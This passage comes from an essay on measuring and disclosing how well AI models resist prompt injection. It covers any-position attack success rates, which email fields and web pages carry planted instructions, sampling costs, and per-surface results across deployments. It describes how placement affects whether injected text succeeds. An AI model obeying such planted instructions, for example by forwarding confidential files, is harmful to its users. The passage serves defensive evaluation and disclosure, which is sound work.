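A developer could honestly summarise the same test as "94% resistant to prompt injection". But a company whose assistant opens every incoming email should plan with the 7.5%, because the 6% partly reflects emails that the assistant ignored. In the last comparison in the second paragraph, moving the text gained only one point over retrying it, which is too little to conclude that moving it helps. A buyer can also use the list of untested places to decide what to test next.

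The statement treats subject lines as fixed and lists attachments as untested. In a real inbox, the sender can usually write the subject too. If so, a developer who ran this test would have to move the subject line to the untested list.

### Would fuller disclosure help attackers?

A developer who published a detailed list of weak positions would help attackers, who would otherwise need many test runs to make one. The ranked list of surfaces that Guo and colleagues built roughly doubled the success rate of a standard injection against GPT-4o on new tasks.

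But a useful claim doesn't have to reveal which positions are most vulnerable. Attackers usually know the editable set already, because anyone who sends an email knows which parts of it they can write. An any-position ASR gives the share of inputs on which some placement works, without revealing which placement. Results by surface, which Anthropic already publishes, reveal more. They can show, for example, that a browser is a better target than a coding tool, but not where on a web page to put the text.

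Developers can give the detailed map to outside evaluators, and the EU's code already has a suitable arrangement for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must generally have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, except when a model is shown to be comparably safe or the company can't find an evaluator. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, and the company must give them adequate access. That access can include the model's internal state and the versions with the fewest safeguards, which are much more sensitive than a map of results by position.

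The evaluator should then publicly confirm that the published statistic matches the map. Without this check, a developer could cite security to hide a result that is merely embarrassing. Companies that build on the model may also need part of the map, because they can't protect a weak field they don't know about.

Keeping the vulnerable positions secret does little to protect a model that anyone can download, since attackers can run the same search on their own copy. For these models, secrecy mostly disadvantages defenders who lack the time or money to run the search themselves.

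### The cost of searching every position

Testing all 7,700 locations on 1,000 images takes 7.7 million classifier runs, which is feasible for a small network but requires too much computation for many larger systems. A tester can instead try a random sample of locations on each image and report the sample size.

Suppose the attack works at a fraction f of the placements on some input. The chance that k random placements all miss is about

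(1 − f)ᵏ.

If a weak area covers at least 3% of the available places (f = 3%), 100 random placements will miss it less than 5% of the time. On 1,000 images, this search takes 100,000 runs instead of 7.7 million. But if the weak area covers only 1% of the places, the same search will miss it more than a third of the time. The developer can report this: "We tried 100 random placements per input and would probably have missed weak areas much smaller than 3%."

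The resulting any-position ASR is a lower bound. For the "Plate" patch, sampling would probably have come close to the true value, since the patch worked at almost half of the locations on a typical vulnerable image. Sampling would do worse on an attack that works at only one or two locations per image. Testers can reduce the risk of missing those locations by adding some that a heuristic picks, such as locations on an object that a segmentation model finds.

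Fendley and colleagues found that other ways of choosing positions had little advantage over random placement, and a short pilot can show whether this is true of a particular system. If the best of 20 random placements breaks barely more inputs than a single one does, a much larger search is probably not worth running. The tester should still report the pilot so that readers know why the search stopped.

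Language models take more compute to run, but they often have fewer placements to test. The coding tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, had only 57 placements, three in each of 19 files. The repeated attempts at one placement, which control for retries, take more compute than testing the different placements.

### When deployments differ

A developer can't know every product that customers will build on a model. One company may connect it to a browser, while another may let it read only internal files. Each robustness claim should therefore state the model version, system prompt, connected tools, safeguards and method of customer access it covers.

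The AI Act's documentation rules require some of this information for high-risk systems. Annex IV lists the system's version, its interaction with other software and hardware, and the forms in which it is sold, such as downloads or API access. A developer who offers both needs a separate claim for each, because a hosted service may block edits to the start of the answer that a downloaded model allows.

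Results by surface help customers with other configurations, but they can't be added together. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of tasks through web pages, 4% through emails and 2% through calendar entries. If the developer used the same tasks for each, the any-position ASR over all three surfaces is between 5% and 11%. It is 5% if every task vulnerable through emails or calendar entries is also vulnerable through web pages, and 11% if no task is vulnerable through more than one surface. A company that switches off the browser would face an ASR between 4% and 6%. An evaluator with the result for each task could calculate the exact figure.

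This calculation works only if removing a surface doesn't change how the agent treats the others. For example, an agent without a browser might read more emails and encounter more planted instructions. Customers who make a large change should run at least a small test of their own.

A claim for one configuration also doesn't establish whether the risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on this because acceptable risk depends on the application. A 6% chance that an assistant archives the wrong newsletter may be tolerable, but the same chance that it forwards a confidential contract probably isn't.
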